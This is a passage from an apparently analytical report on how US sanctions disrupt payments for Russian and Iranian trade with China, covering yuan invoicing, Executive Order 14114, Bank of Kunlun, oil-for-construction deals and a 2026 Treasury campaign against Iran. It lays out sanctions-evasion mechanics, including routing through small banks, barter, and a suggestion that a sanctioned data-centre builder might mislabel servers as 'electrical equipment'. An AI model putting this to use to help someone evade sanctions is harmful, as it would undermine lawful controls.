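Before the war, Russian importers paid mostly in dollars and euros and made little use of the yuan. The yuan's share rose sharply from early 2022, while the rouble's did not. By the first half of 2023, Russia and China were settling about 75 per cent of their trade in yuan, according to press reports cited by Jiao and Wei.

The paper's coefficients imply that the sanctions did less damage to imports from China where more of the trade was invoiced in yuan. The first SWIFT round cut these imports by about 14 per cent with no yuan invoicing and about 6.5 per cent with half the trade in yuan, and had no effect with all of it in yuan. In the second round, the estimated effect was a fall of about 9 per cent with no yuan invoicing and a rise of about 6 per cent with half the trade in yuan.

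A straightforward explanation is that a disconnected Russian bank could still pay from a yuan account in China if it had another way to send the instruction, such as CIPS. The weak results for other non-Western countries are consistent with this, since their currencies were a much poorer alternative for Russian importers.

But companies choose their currency, and those that switched to yuan may also have had the closest ties to Chinese suppliers or banks. Those ties could explain some of the yuan's apparent benefit. The customs records also show only the invoice currency, and a company can pay in a different one. Jiao and Wei think the invoices are a fairly good guide for imports, because the yuan share they found in them was close to the reported 75 per cent.

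Using yuan did much less for companies whose Western bank had left. Their imports from China fell by about 38 per cent if they used no yuan and by about 31 per cent if they used it for all their trade. A company that lost its account at Citibank, for example, needed a new bank before its choice of currency could matter. In 2016, Western banks handled 46.8 per cent of Russia's import transactions, while China's four largest banks handled 0.27 per cent.

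The draft offers some support for this reading. Imports from non-Western countries fell by about 28 per cent for customers of Western banks that shrank or grew more slowly than the Russian banking sector, but did not clearly fall for customers of Western banks that grew faster. However, Western banks probably served many of the foreign companies in Russia, some of which were closing their operations at the time. Part of the 34.6 per cent may be due to these customers leaving rather than to banks leaving.

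The method assigns no bank to companies that were not trading in 2017, so the estimates also leave out importers that started up after the invasion to replace Western supplies.

### Barter

Jiao and Wei also tested whether barter helped Russian companies avoid using banks. Customs records don't label barter deals, so Jiao and Wei looked at companies that both imported from and exported to the same country. A company that sells timber to China and buys machine parts there could, in principle, exchange one for the other and need very little money.

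Companies that both imported and exported did no better at importing from China than companies that only imported. After the first SWIFT round, their purchases fell by about 16 per cent more, and after the second there was no clear difference. In exporting from Russia, the two-way traders did better in India and Turkey but worse in some other countries. Overall, the draft finds no significant role for barter.

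This is only moderate evidence against barter, because most companies that trade in both directions pay in the usual way. The test also misses barter deals split between two Russian companies, such as when one exports logs and another receives machine parts. The data end in December 2023, just before paying Chinese suppliers became harder, which may have made barter more attractive.

### Executive Order 14114

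On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which added secondary sanctions on foreign banks to the main US sanctions programme against Russia. OFAC could already blacklist someone for giving material support to a sanctioned Russian, but the new order specified the kinds of business for which a foreign bank could lose access to the US financial system.

According to *OFAC Creates New Russia-Related Secondary Sanctions Risks for Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, a foreign bank could face penalties for significant transactions on behalf of anyone OFAC had sanctioned for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. It could also face penalties for significant transactions or services involving Russia's "military-industrial base". OFAC's definition of that term covers the same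 five sectors and anyone who helps supply certain listed goods.

Gibson Dunn interprets the order as one that can reach payments for a company OFAC has never sanctioned, provided the company works in one of the five sectors. A Chinese bank that handled a payment for transformers at a Russian data centre could therefore risk secondary sanctions because the buyer was in construction or technology, even if transformers were not on the list.

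The listed goods included certain machine tools, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, electronic test equipment, bearings, advanced optical systems, navigation instruments, lubricants and propellants. They did not have to be American or subject to US export controls. Gibson Dunn notes that the order worked rather like an export-control regime for foreign goods, with penalties for the banks that handled the payments.

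The order's definition of a foreign financial institution included money-transfer businesses, insurers, currency dealers and commodity brokers as well as ordinary banks. Moving a payment from a bank to an exchange house would not take it outside the order.

In June 2024 the US Treasury extended the threat of secondary sanctions to dealings with essentially all the Russians it had sanctioned under the programme. This raised the number of people and companies covered from about 1,200 to more than 4,500, according to *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* in the trade-finance magazine GTR. The additions included Sberbank and VTB. Koning (2024), in *The intensifying effort to isolate Russia's banks*, explains that under the December order a Chinese bank could still handle payments for cars or dishwashers, but after June even a dishwasher payment could be risky if the buyer's money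 came from Sberbank. Payments for crude oil and agricultural products remained exempt.

### Why the yuan gave no protection

OFAC stated that the order applied to transactions in any currency. Suppose a Russian tractor factory buys Chinese bearings for 20 million yuan, about $3 million, and its bank pays a bank in Shenzhen. No American person, product or dollar is involved, but OFAC can still bar the Shenzhen bank from holding correspondent accounts at American banks, which would then have ten days to close them. The bank's other clients, who export toys to Texas or buy oil in dollars, would lose the dollar payment service they depend on.

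Unlike most secondary sanctions, the order also did not require the bank to know what it was paying for. Under US export controls, a bank is generally liable only if it knowingly helps with a forbidden sale. Under the order, OFAC could punish a bank even if a customer had deceived it, though OFAC still considered what the managers knew when deciding whether a transaction was "significant".

The inequality used earlier shows why this would lead banks to reject harmless payments. Suppose one in a hundred Russian payments hides listed goods, and there is a one in 200 chance that OFAC will catch such a payment and cut off the bank. Any given payment then has a one in 20,000 chance of ending the bank's US access. If that access is worth $20 billion, the expected loss is $1 million per payment. A bank that earns $1,000 from a payment should therefore refuse it, even if the invoice is for ordinary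 goods such as dishwashers.

For a small bank whose US access is worth $5 million, the expected loss on the same payment is only $250, so the bank accepts it. The large bank could reduce its risk with careful checks, but these might easily cost more than the $1,000 fee. Gibson Dunn expected some banks to go further than the order required to avoid the cost of compliance.

### Payments and trade after the order

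Banks reacted before OFAC punished any of them. Turkish banks stopped some Russian payments in December 2023 and tightened their checks, according to press reports cited by GTR. In June 2024 the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said that the largest Chinese institutions had been trying to comply and had "a very strong motive not to be designated". GTR reported that OFAC had not yet used the order against a foreign bank. In January 2025 OFAC sanctioned Keremet Bank, a Kyrgyz lender it accused of helping a Russian bank evade sanctions.

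Chinese exports to Russia were 15.7 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. Koning cites calculations by The Bell, a Russian news outlet, that Russia's imports from Turkey had also fallen by 33.8 per cent, and those from Kazakhstan by 24.5 per cent, since the start of 2024 compared with 2023.

The sharpest change was in "Tier 1" goods, the processors, memory chips and other circuits that the US Commerce Department considers most important for Russian precision weapons. Koning charted Chinese customs data for these goods on his blog, Moneyness (2024). Before the invasion, China typically sold Russia about $5 million of them a month. Sales then rose to between $10 million and $34 million a month, but fell below $5 million after the order.

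That is a fall of at least half, compared with 15.7 per cent for all goods. This is strong evidence that the order affected sensitive trade, because a general slowdown in Russian demand would probably not have hit these chips so much harder than other goods. But the figures cover only mainland China, and Hong Kong had also become a major source of the chips. They also depend on exporters labelling their goods correctly, and the order gave exporters a new reason to mislabel them.

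### How much of the fall was due to the order?

Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, were too small a part of China's exports to Russia to explain the overall decline. The US Treasury estimated that Chinese suppliers sold Russia $5.2 billion of these goods in 2023, when China's total exports to Russia were about $111 billion. If all the dual-use trade had stopped, the total would have fallen by less than 5 per cent, so most of the trade lost in March 2024 must have been in ordinary goods.

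Banks may have rejected ordinary payments because they could not easily tell them from payments that risked secondary sanctions. The declines in Russia's imports from Turkey and Kazakhstan fit this explanation, as does the timing of the Turkish refusals. But weaker demand in Russia could also have reduced imports from several countries at once.

Chinese exports to Russia were also unusually strong in 2023, rising by 46.9 per cent to a level 64.2 per cent above that of 2021, according to the NATO Association of Canada. Replacing a departed Western supplier boosts growth only once. If monthly exports fell 15.7 per cent from their 2023 average, they would still be about 38 per cent above the 2021 average.

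Some Chinese goods may also have reached Russia through Kazakhstan. B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, found that Russia's direct imports from China levelled off from 2023 while Chinese exports to Kazakhstan jumped. This is hard to reconcile with The Bell's finding that Russian imports from Kazakhstan fell in early 2024, though trade inside the customs union is easy to undercount.

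A better test would compare customers of cautious Chinese banks with customers of less cautious ones. Jiao and Wei did this for Russian banks, but their data stop nine days after the order. Without such a comparison, we can say only that the order probably explains most of the fall in sensitive goods and a substantial but uncertain part of the fall in everything else.

The overall decline was also fairly brief. Chinese customs recorded about $115 billion of exports to Russia in 2024, around 4 per cent more than in 2023, so the March fall probably did not continue all year.

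| Period | Goods | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All Chinese exports to Russia | about +12% |
| 2023 | All | +46.9% |
| March 2024 | All | −15.7% |
| 2024 | All | about +4% |
| First half of 2025 | All | −9% |
| First half of 2025 | Cars | about −50% |
| First half of 2025 | Everything except cars | +4% |

Chinese exports to Russia fell again in 2025, but this time banks were probably not the main cause. Total exports fell by 9 per cent in the first half of the year, according to *While China's car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (2025) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Car exports halved, while all other exports grew by 4 per cent. Cars had therefore been roughly a quarter of the total, and their decline reduced total exports by about 12 percentage points, while growth in other goods added back about 3.

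Russia had sharply raised the recycling fee on imported cars in October 2024 and raised it again in January 2025, to protect its own carmakers. Chinese exports of industrial robots, conveyor systems, industrial ovens and metal-rolling machines to Russia doubled. Trade in these goods should also have suffered if Chinese banks had been blocking payments in general, especially since they were closer than family cars to the goods Washington was trying to stop. The recycling fee cannot explain the fall in March 2024, though, because Russia had not yet raised it.

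In June 2024, Koning wondered how Russia could import Chinese cars, appliances or smartphones if its banks were cut off from Chinese ones. A year later, BOFIT concluded that Chinese and Russian companies had generally found other ways to pay, despite many Russian news stories about payment problems. However, China's laptop exports to Russia fell by 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. BOFIT doesn't explain the fall, and payment problems are only one possible cause.

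China also continued to export sensitive goods to Russia on a considerable scale, including $1.9 billion of high-priority dual-use goods in the first half of 2025, according to OSW. At that rate, the annual total would be $3.8 billion, about a quarter less than the Treasury's figure of $5.2 billion for 2023, though the two figures may cover different lists of goods. Tier 1 chips are only one part of the high-priority list, so the early fall in chip exports is a poor guide to trade in the full list.

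These goods have also become harder to track because Russia no longer officially publishes its aggregated customs data, so researchers rely on other countries' figures and unofficial records (Kyiv School of Economics [KSE], 2026). KSE's *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026) found that Russia's reliance on China for high-priority goods rose sharply from a prewar level of 25–30 per cent. Taiwan and South Korea, two of the main makers of advanced chips, kept selling directly to Russia until early 2023 and then cut back. By the time Washington threatened Chinese banks, Russia had few other places to buy the most advanced components.

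### Smaller banks and longer routes

Russia kept paying partly by switching to banks with less to lose from sanctions. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes regional Chinese banks handling payments for sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil. Koning suggested that China might let a small bank lose access to dollars so that it could keep serving Russia, as Bank of Kunlun had done for Iran.

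*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) found that sanctioned banks often kept their access to the international system, but only through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries. In countries where sanctions expanded sharply, banks that were not themselves sanctioned also lost Western connections and turned to the yuan. Elsewhere, there was very little movement away from the dollar on average.

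Routing a payment through an extra bank can hide the connection between a Russian buyer and a large Chinese bank, but the extra bank can also refuse the payment. If each bank rejects 5 per cent of such payments, a route through two banks fails about 10 per cent of the time and a route through five about 23 per cent. A rejected payment normally comes back to the sender, unlike the Akkuyu money frozen in New York. The buyer can then try another route, but a month's delay on a $100 million payment costs $1.25 million if the buyer borrows at 15 per cent a year.

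Russian buyers also pay more for the goods themselves. The median price of sanctioned products that Russia bought from China rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for sanctioned goods from other countries, according to a BOFIT study reported by Fortune (2025).

Payment problems do not explain the whole difference. Chinese suppliers faced less competition after Western companies left, so they could charge more even when payments went through without trouble. Russia may also have started buying more advanced Chinese products in place of Western ones. The price data begin in 2021, nearly three years before Washington threatened the banks. The 87 per cent figure therefore includes the cost of losing Western suppliers as well as the cost of getting payments accepted.

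Higher prices also mean that export values can overstate how much Russia obtains. If the value of a sanctioned product rose by 50 per cent while its price rose by 87 per cent, Russia received about a fifth less of it. BOFIT economist Simola (2026) concludes in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions have raised Russia's costs and constrained its access to finance and technology, but that governments could still tighten the sanctions.

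Payment problems persisted in June 2026. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, told an economic forum in St Petersburg that payment routes had become "many times more complex". He complained that intermediary banks often rejected payments without explaining why (Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*). Most trade between China and Russia no longer used the dollar by then, but the Chinese banks handling it still had dollar business to protect.

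## Bank of Kunlun and oil-for-construction: Iran's trade with China

Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank with almost no dollar business to protect, was for years the main channel for payments between China and Iran. The US Treasury cut it off from American correspondent banks in 2012, but it kept serving Iran. According to a newspaper investigation published in October 2025, China and Iran later also began exchanging oil for construction. Both methods are relevant to a cluster builder because Iran used them to get equipment and large construction projects while under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

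Bank of Kunlun started as a credit cooperative in Karamay, an oil town in China's far west. China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a state oil company, bought it in 2009 and gave it its present name in 2010, according to Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper.

Chinese buyers paid yuan for Iranian oil into accounts at Kunlun, and Iran spent the money on Chinese goods. Suppose a refiner buys 2 million barrels at $60 each. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, it pays 816 million yuan into an account that an Iranian bank holds at Kunlun. An Iranian utility then orders transformers from a Chinese factory for 200 million yuan. Kunlun pays the factory from the Iranian account, leaving Iran 616 million yuan to spend. Both transfers take place inside China, so neither needs a bank in New York.

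### Cut off in 2012

On 31 July 2012 the Treasury barred American banks from opening correspondent accounts for Kunlun and gave any bank that already had one ten days to close it, according to OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012). It acted under CISADA, a 2010 law that targets foreign banks for providing significant services to Iranian banks on its sanctions lists. Kunlun had served more than six of these Iranian banks. The Treasury imposed the same penalty on an Iraqi bank that day. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Drops CISADA Bomb on Two Banks* (2012) noted that the Treasury had never used the penalty before that day.

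The threat of sanctions worked on most banks, and Kunlun was an exception. The Treasury had briefed more than 120 banks and regulators in over 60 countries about the law, and OFAC reported that the overwhelming majority of them changed their practices.

The penalty was also fairly narrow. It punished Kunlun for its work for sanctioned Iranian banks and did not apply to CNPC. Washington was not trying to stop every Chinese payment for Iranian oil that summer, and the law firm White & Case noted that Chinese banks had just received a renewable 180-day exception from a separate sanctions law.

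China could let Kunlun be sanctioned because bigger institutions did not depend on it. *Navigating the gray zone* (Small, 2026) describes the bank as a shield for larger Chinese banks with closer ties to the global financial system. They could keep Iranian payments off their own books and leave Kunlun to face the sanctions. Once Kunlun had been cut off, repeating the threat achieved little, because *V*, as defined earlier, had fallen close to zero and almost any profit justified another Iranian customer. *How China Helped Iran Cushion the Blow of Sanctions*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the cut-off strengthened Kunlun's position in the Iran trade and that the bank grew rapidly.

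The published figures for Kunlun's volume measure different things. In its 2012 notice, OFAC cited "millions of dollars" of transactions, and the Journal put the services that led to the penalty at hundreds of millions. Those figures cover the conduct Washington objected to, which may have been a small part of the bank's business. Small puts total trade between China and Iran at $51.8 billion in 2014. If half of that went through Kunlun, the bank processed about $26 billion that year. That share is a guess, but a main channel for trade on this scale must have carried billions of dollars a year.

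### Did machinery exports fall by a quarter?

The 2012 sanctions reportedly cut Chinese machinery exports to Iran by about a quarter from their 2011 level. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Chinese customs recorded total exports to Iran of nearly $15 billion in 2011 and under $12 billion in 2012, a fall of a little over a fifth. Machinery exports could easily have fallen slightly more than that, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

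Even if the figure is right, the sanctions on Kunlun explain little of the decline, because the Treasury imposed them with only five months of the year left. Swift had disconnected Iranian banks in March. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July, and the rial collapsed in the autumn, so Iranian importers had less to spend on machinery from any country. The decline was also brief, and by 2014 Chinese exports to Iran were well above their 2011 level, even though Kunlun was still cut off from banks in New York.

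### The threat to CNPC

Kunlun narrowed its Iranian business in 2018, when its owner, CNPC, also came under threat. The United States had left the nuclear agreement that May and was restoring its sanctions. According to Small, it threatened measures that would have hit CNPC itself. CNPC operated around the world and could tolerate Kunlun losing its dollar accounts, but it needed to keep its own.

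Kunlun told clients orally that it would stop accepting yuan payments from Iran on 1 November 2018, according to a Reuters report cited by Liberty Times. Small writes that the bank limited most of its Iranian business to humanitarian goods and other trade that sanctions did not cover. CNPC also cancelled a planned $600 million investment in the South Pars gas field, which suggests that Kunlun was expendable only as long as the penalties did not extend beyond the bank.

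Whether the bank later returned to the oil trade is unclear. The US Treasury said that a "significant portion" of Iran's oil revenue was on deposit there as of 2022. Those deposits could be new payments or old money that Iran had not managed to spend. Liberty Times claims that almost all Chinese payments for Iranian oil still go through Kunlun. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), by Ayres and Tsering of the congressional commission USCC, is hard to reconcile with that claim because it describes a network of provincial banks with little exposure to the dollar.

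Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank is one of the smaller banks that US officials have watched. TRM Labs, a firm that traces illicit finance, studied leaked payment instructions linked to Iran and found more than 900 accounts at Chinese banks, about 240 of them at Chouzhou. The Insider's *Китайский банк чаще других фигурировал в платежах российской A7* describes one planned payment of $101,300 for Chinese steel coil, an ordinary purchase for a construction or engineering firm. The supplier's paperwork listed an account at Chouzhou, and the instructions routed the money through an Iranian state bank and an exchange company.

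The documents do not establish who sent the money or whether Chouzhou received it. The bank denies receiving transfers from that exchange company and disputes some of the leaked account data. Former US officials said they did not sanction the bank because they struggled to prove what it knew and feared the effect on relations with Beijing and on China's financial system. Washington has since grown more willing to threaten Iran's bankers. JNS's *Treasury imposes new sanctions on Iranian oil smuggling network* reports warning letters to two unnamed Chinese banks in April 2026.

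### Oil for construction

A closed yuan account works best for a country that buys about as much from China as it sells there, but Iran sells far more. Ayres and Tsering estimate that it exported $53 billion of oil to China in 2023 and imported $10 billion of Chinese goods. That left $43 billion in yuan, most of which Iran probably tried to turn into dollars, euros or other assets through front companies. Construction gives Iran another way to spend the yuan.

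Norman and Areddy (2025), in *How China Secretly Pays Iran for Oil and Avoids U.S. Sanctions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, described such an arrangement on the basis of accounts from current and former Western officials:

1. An Iranian-controlled company records an oil sale to a Chinese buyer linked to Zhuhai Zhenrong, a state-owned oil trader under US sanctions.
2. The Chinese buyer deposits the money with an entity called Chuxin.
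3. Chuxin pays Chinese contractors for work on projects in Iran.
4. Sinosure, China's state export-credit insurer, insures those projects.

For the two countries this is barter, since Iran gives up oil and receives a refinery or an airport. The companies still use money, but the oil buyer pays in China and the contractor can collect there. This leaves no construction payment to Iran that a New York bank could freeze the way JPMorgan froze the money for Akkuyu.

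The insurance covers a different risk, that Iran stops shipping oil while a contractor is partway through a project. Export-credit insurance normally compensates the contractor, or the bank that lent to it, when a foreign customer fails to pay. Without it, a Chinese contractor would bear that risk itself, in a country where it could not easily sue or seize assets.

China already had a model for this in Iraq. According to Small, Sinosure backs infrastructure projects there under a 2018 agreement with Iraq's finance ministry, in return for 100,000 barrels of oil a day over 20 years. At $65 a barrel, that is about $2.4 billion a year. Small would not be surprised if Iran and China had copied the arrangement, but he does not know when they began theirs or whether it is part of the 25-year partnership agreement they signed in 2021.

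### How well established is it?

The officials estimated that up to $8.4 billion flowed through Chuxin in 2024, or an average of up to $700 million a month. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper that relayed the investigation, reports consistent monthly deposits by the buyer of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also cites a US government estimate that Iran exported about $43 billion of crude oil that year. If 90 per cent of that went to China, the oil-for-construction arrangement accounted for at most 22 per cent of China's purchases.

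| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| China buys most of Iran's exported oil | Strong: tanker tracking and US government estimates agree, although Chinese customs record no such imports |
| Sinosure backs Chinese projects in Iran | Strong: AidData, a research group, found it in 16 of 54 documented deals from 2000 to 2023 |
| Chuxin takes the oil money and pays contractors | Moderate: unnamed officials who drew on financial documents, intelligence and diplomatic contacts |
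| The flow reached $8.4bn in 2024 | Weaker: some of the same officials, who gave it as an upper figure |

Nobody outside the arrangement has publicly identified Chuxin. It is not on the Chinese regulator's list of about 4,300 banking institutions, and the Journal could not find it in public company records. Small notes that the contracts have not been published. His account, the USCC staff paper and a brief by FDD repeat the $8.4 billion figure, but all three rely on the Journal, so they do not independently confirm it.

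China's Foreign Ministry told the Journal that it was "unaware of the arrangement" and opposed illegal unilateral sanctions, but it did not deny that the arrangement exists. Sinosure and Zhuhai Zhenrong did not comment, according to Iran International's *China uses secret network to pay Iran for oil* (2025). Neither Sinosure nor Chuxin was under US sanctions at the time. Sanctioning Sinosure would be a much bigger step than sanctioning Kunlun was, because Sinosure has, by its own account, supported more than $9 trillion of trade and investment worldwide.

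### What Iran needed and what it paid

Kunlun and Chuxin both depended on oil. China wanted it in large, regular quantities, and each cargo earned Iran credit that it could spend in China. Small thinks such schemes work best for countries with substantial, predictable exports of energy or other commodities.

They also needed a Chinese state willing to help. A state-owned company provided the Bank of Kunlun, and the state insurer backed the construction. Beijing had both commercial and strategic reasons for this. According to Small, China values Iran partly because it can draw American attention away from East Asia. Third, they needed suppliers who would take yuan in China, as Chinese factories and contractors readily do.

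Iran paid for all this partly by selling its oil at a discount. Ayres and Tsering put the usual discount at $10 to $30 a barrel below the world benchmark. *How China secretly funds Tehran* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports a lower estimate, $8 to $10 in 2025, from the commission Ayres and Tsering work for.

Selling oil at a discount raises the cost of what Iran builds with the proceeds. If a power station is priced at $560 million, the benchmark is $65 a barrel and Iran sells at a $9 discount, it must ship 10 million barrels. Those barrels would have brought $650 million at the benchmark price, so the station costs Iran 16 per cent more than its contract price. At a $30 discount, Iran would have to ship 16 million barrels worth $1.04 billion, or 86 per cent more than the contract price. Part of the discount compensates the refiner for its own sanctions risk, and that part would probably remain even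 if payment were easy.

The contractor may also charge more because Iran has few other bidders. If it adds 20 per cent, the same station costs $672 million, and with the $9 discount Iran has to supply oil worth $780 million, 39 per cent more than the original price. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but Small writes that Chinese firms have used Iran's limited options to secure advantageous terms.

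Iran seems to have disliked its dependence on China. After the 2015 nuclear agreement eased sanctions, it sought telecommunications equipment from Ericsson and Nokia to avoid relying only on the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. Its trade with China also declined, although cheaper oil would have reduced the value of that trade anyway.

Delay is harder to measure. Ayres and Tsering report that payment for the oil typically arrives within 45 days, modestly longer than the 30 days or so after loading that is common for crude oil. Arranging construction took much longer. Xi Jinping, China's president, raised the idea of a broad partnership during a visit to Iran in 2016, but the countries signed it only in March 2021 and announced its start in January 2022. Some of that delay was Iran's choice, because it spent part of that time courting European firms.

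The partnership was supposed to bring $400 billion of investment over 25 years, an average of $16 billion a year. The $8.4 billion reported for 2024 is about half that, though it may not be part of the partnership. These national totals do not measure delays to particular airports or refineries.

### Could a cluster builder do the same?

Paying Chinese contractors in China would be the easiest part to copy. A private builder with yuan could pay a Chinese construction company or transformer factory directly, without an intermediary like Chuxin. The contractor would also need local currency for wages and materials at the site, which the host government could supply or the builder could buy.

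Finding a commodity is harder. The $10 billion payment considered earlier, spread over forty months, would take about 147,000 barrels of oil a day at $56 a barrel, nearly 50% more than Iraq's agreement with Sinosure. Iraq exports more than 3 million barrels a day and could spare that much. Gabon produces a little over 200,000 and would have to commit roughly two-thirds of its output for more than three years. A state not under sanctions would do better to sell its oil normally at $65 a barrel and pay the contractors itself, which would take about 126,000 barrels a day.

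A private company with no oil could buy some and send it to China, but it would have to pay the producer first, perhaps in dollars, so it would still have a payment problem. A mining company with its own copper would be better placed, as would a developer whose host government contributed oil in return for a share of the site. Ayres and Tsering mention small private barter deals in which Chinese car dealers accepted grain from Russian customers. A dealer can resell a few truckloads of grain, but a contractor building a data centre would need a trader able to sell commodities worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

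Support from Beijing is the condition a builder could least control. Sinosure routinely insures foreign projects, so it might openly cover a lawful site in an unsanctioned country. If Washington then sanctioned the site, Beijing would have to decide whether it was worth as much trouble as Iran. A small state could not offer China as much influence in the Middle East as Iran can, and a private company could offer even less, though Beijing might still help if Chinese firms would use the computers.

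The insurer's terms could also limit the choice of suppliers. Brad Parks, who runs AidData, told the Journal that Sinosure-backed deals typically require every creditor and construction contractor to be part of the same arrangement. A builder that wanted a Chinese contractor and a German turbine might therefore have to pay for the turbine separately, through an ordinary bank.

Barter can sometimes secure foreign equipment. In 2025 Iran received several used Airbus A330s from China in exchange for oil, according to Iranian media reports cited by Iran International. The seller was someone in China who already had the planes, not Airbus. A builder hoping to swap oil or copper for American-designed chips would also need to find someone who already had them and was willing to trade, and the chips would still be subject to US export controls.

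## The 2026 Iran campaign: how far Washington will go against large banks and states

On 24 August 2026 the US Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut Iran's remaining foreign financial ties. Iran's trade with China had survived earlier sanctions partly because Washington punished small institutions such as Bank of Kunlun and spared the large ones. This time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened any bank that helped Iran, and even whole countries. The campaign is therefore the best recent evidence of how far Washington will act on such threats.

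The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February. Iran struck back at American allies in the region and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which was still contested in November, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions alleged Iran ‘shadow-banking’ networks* (2026). The war gave Washington a strong motive to punish Iran's bankers, but with oil prices high, it also had reason to avoid another economic shock.

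On the campaign's first day, OFAC named five sectors of the Iranian economy, including technology, shipping and gold, and claimed the power to sanction anyone in the world who operates in them, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. A Taiwanese company that installed servers at an Iranian data centre could now face sanctions for working in the technology sector, and OFAC would not have to show that the servers had a military use.

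OFAC also listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships. They included Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong company accused of buying laser equipment for an Iranian military university, and four Hong Kong firms that had each sent it or its network tens of thousands of dollars. According to Business Standard's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions*, Derek Scissors, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, called such listings meaningless because Iran's suppliers can create new companies faster than OFAC can name them. A bank is much harder to replace because it needs a licence, capital and other banks willing to deal with it.

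### Blacklisting a bank

OFAC put Golden Global, an investment bank in Istanbul, on the SDN List on 4 September. The bank was Turkey's 36th largest, with assets of about $663 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *US swings sanctions stick at Turkish bank*. The Treasury alleges in *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* (2026) that the bank existed to bring Iran's revenue from oil sales to China into Turkey, where money changers turned it into cash and gold. The bank denies the allegations.

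Suppose an ordinary Turkish customer of Golden Global owes a German manufacturer $2 million for pumps. If Golden Global pays in dollars, the New York correspondent must freeze the money. If it pays in euros, no American bank has to take part, but the manufacturer's bank could lose its US accounts for handling a significant transaction for Golden Global, so it will probably refuse the payment. OFAC issued a temporary licence so that customers and other banks could wind down their business with Golden Global, according to its notice *Iran-related Designations; Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026).

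An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) argued that the listing's real purpose was to influence other banks. He expected Iranian money to move to Turkey as Gulf banks refused it, and saw the listing as a warning to Turkish banks not to accept it.

Ten days later OFAC listed VTB, the Russian bank, for helping Iran evade sanctions. VTB had already been on the SDN List since February 2022, when it held nearly 20 per cent of Russia's banking assets and was one of the largest institutions OFAC had ever blocked, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Blocking Sanctions on VTB Bank and Other Major Russian Financial Institutions*. American banks already had to freeze its payments, and foreign banks risked secondary sanctions for dealing with it, so the new listing added little immediate pressure. But if Washington lifted its Russia sanctions, the Iran listing would still keep VTB out of the dollar system.

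### Closing a bank's American accounts

The Treasury used a narrower measure against Banque Misr, a large Egyptian bank. On 28 August the department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed a Section 311 rule against the bank's five branches in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). FinCEN estimated that the branches had processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that might be fronts for Iran, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

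The rule would forbid US banks to keep accounts for Banque Misr's UAE branches. The branches could still try to send dollars through a New York account held by another foreign bank or by their head office in Cairo. FinCEN therefore wants US banks to take reasonable steps to reject such payments and to check the accounts they keep for foreign banks more closely. The rule would not freeze Banque Misr's property or restrict its business in Egypt.

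The suspected business was already shrinking. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that about $520 million of the $1.8 billion dates from the most recent twelve months. That is about $43 million a month, down from $71 million a month over the preceding year and a half.

The public could comment on the proposal until 1 October, and in late November the ban was not yet in force, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran* (2026). But a proposal can badly damage a bank even before it takes effect. FinCEN proposed the same measure in February 2018 against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail within two weeks.

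On 1 October the Treasury sanctioned A7, a Russian-linked payment network that Iran also used, and proposed a rule prohibiting certain transfers involving intermediary companies that forwarded A7's payments. According to National Law Review, these companies had processed more than $17 billion in eighteen months, using false trade documents to make the payments look like ordinary business. A cluster builder under sanctions might use a similar network, with an invoice for "electrical equipment" instead of AI servers. Once US banks know the name of the forwarding company, they can stop its payments without establishing what the equipment is.

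### Removing the warning

On 5 October OFAC warned foreign banks that it could punish them at any time, without notice, if they kept dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks. The alert made waiting riskier for banks, though it did not freeze money or close accounts. In August Bessent had spoken of giving people a "cure period", Common Dreams reported.

A bank might have US access worth $1 billion and earn $500,000 a year from an account it holds for an Iranian bank. If it expects a warning before any penalty, it can keep the account until the warning comes. If OFAC might act without notice, even a one in 1,000 chance of losing US access means an expected loss of $1 million, so the bank should close the account now.

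By early October OFAC had listed nine financial companies under the campaign, according to National Law Review's count. Only Golden Global and VTB were banks. Two of the others were Golden Global's subsidiaries, and the rest were exchange businesses, cryptocurrency companies and similar firms.

### The threat against whole countries

Bessent wrote in the Financial Times that any nation serving as a "financial artery" for Iran should expect to share its isolation, and said such countries would lose access to the dollar system, according to Fortune (2026). The Treasury promised each country a "defined timeline" for ending the business it had identified. Arise News reported that the Treasury did not publish the deadlines.

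Section 311 lets the Treasury find that an entire foreign jurisdiction is a money-laundering concern, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026). A rule based on that finding could close the American accounts of every bank in the country, including those that had never had an Iranian customer. A server maker there would then struggle to receive dollars from anyone.

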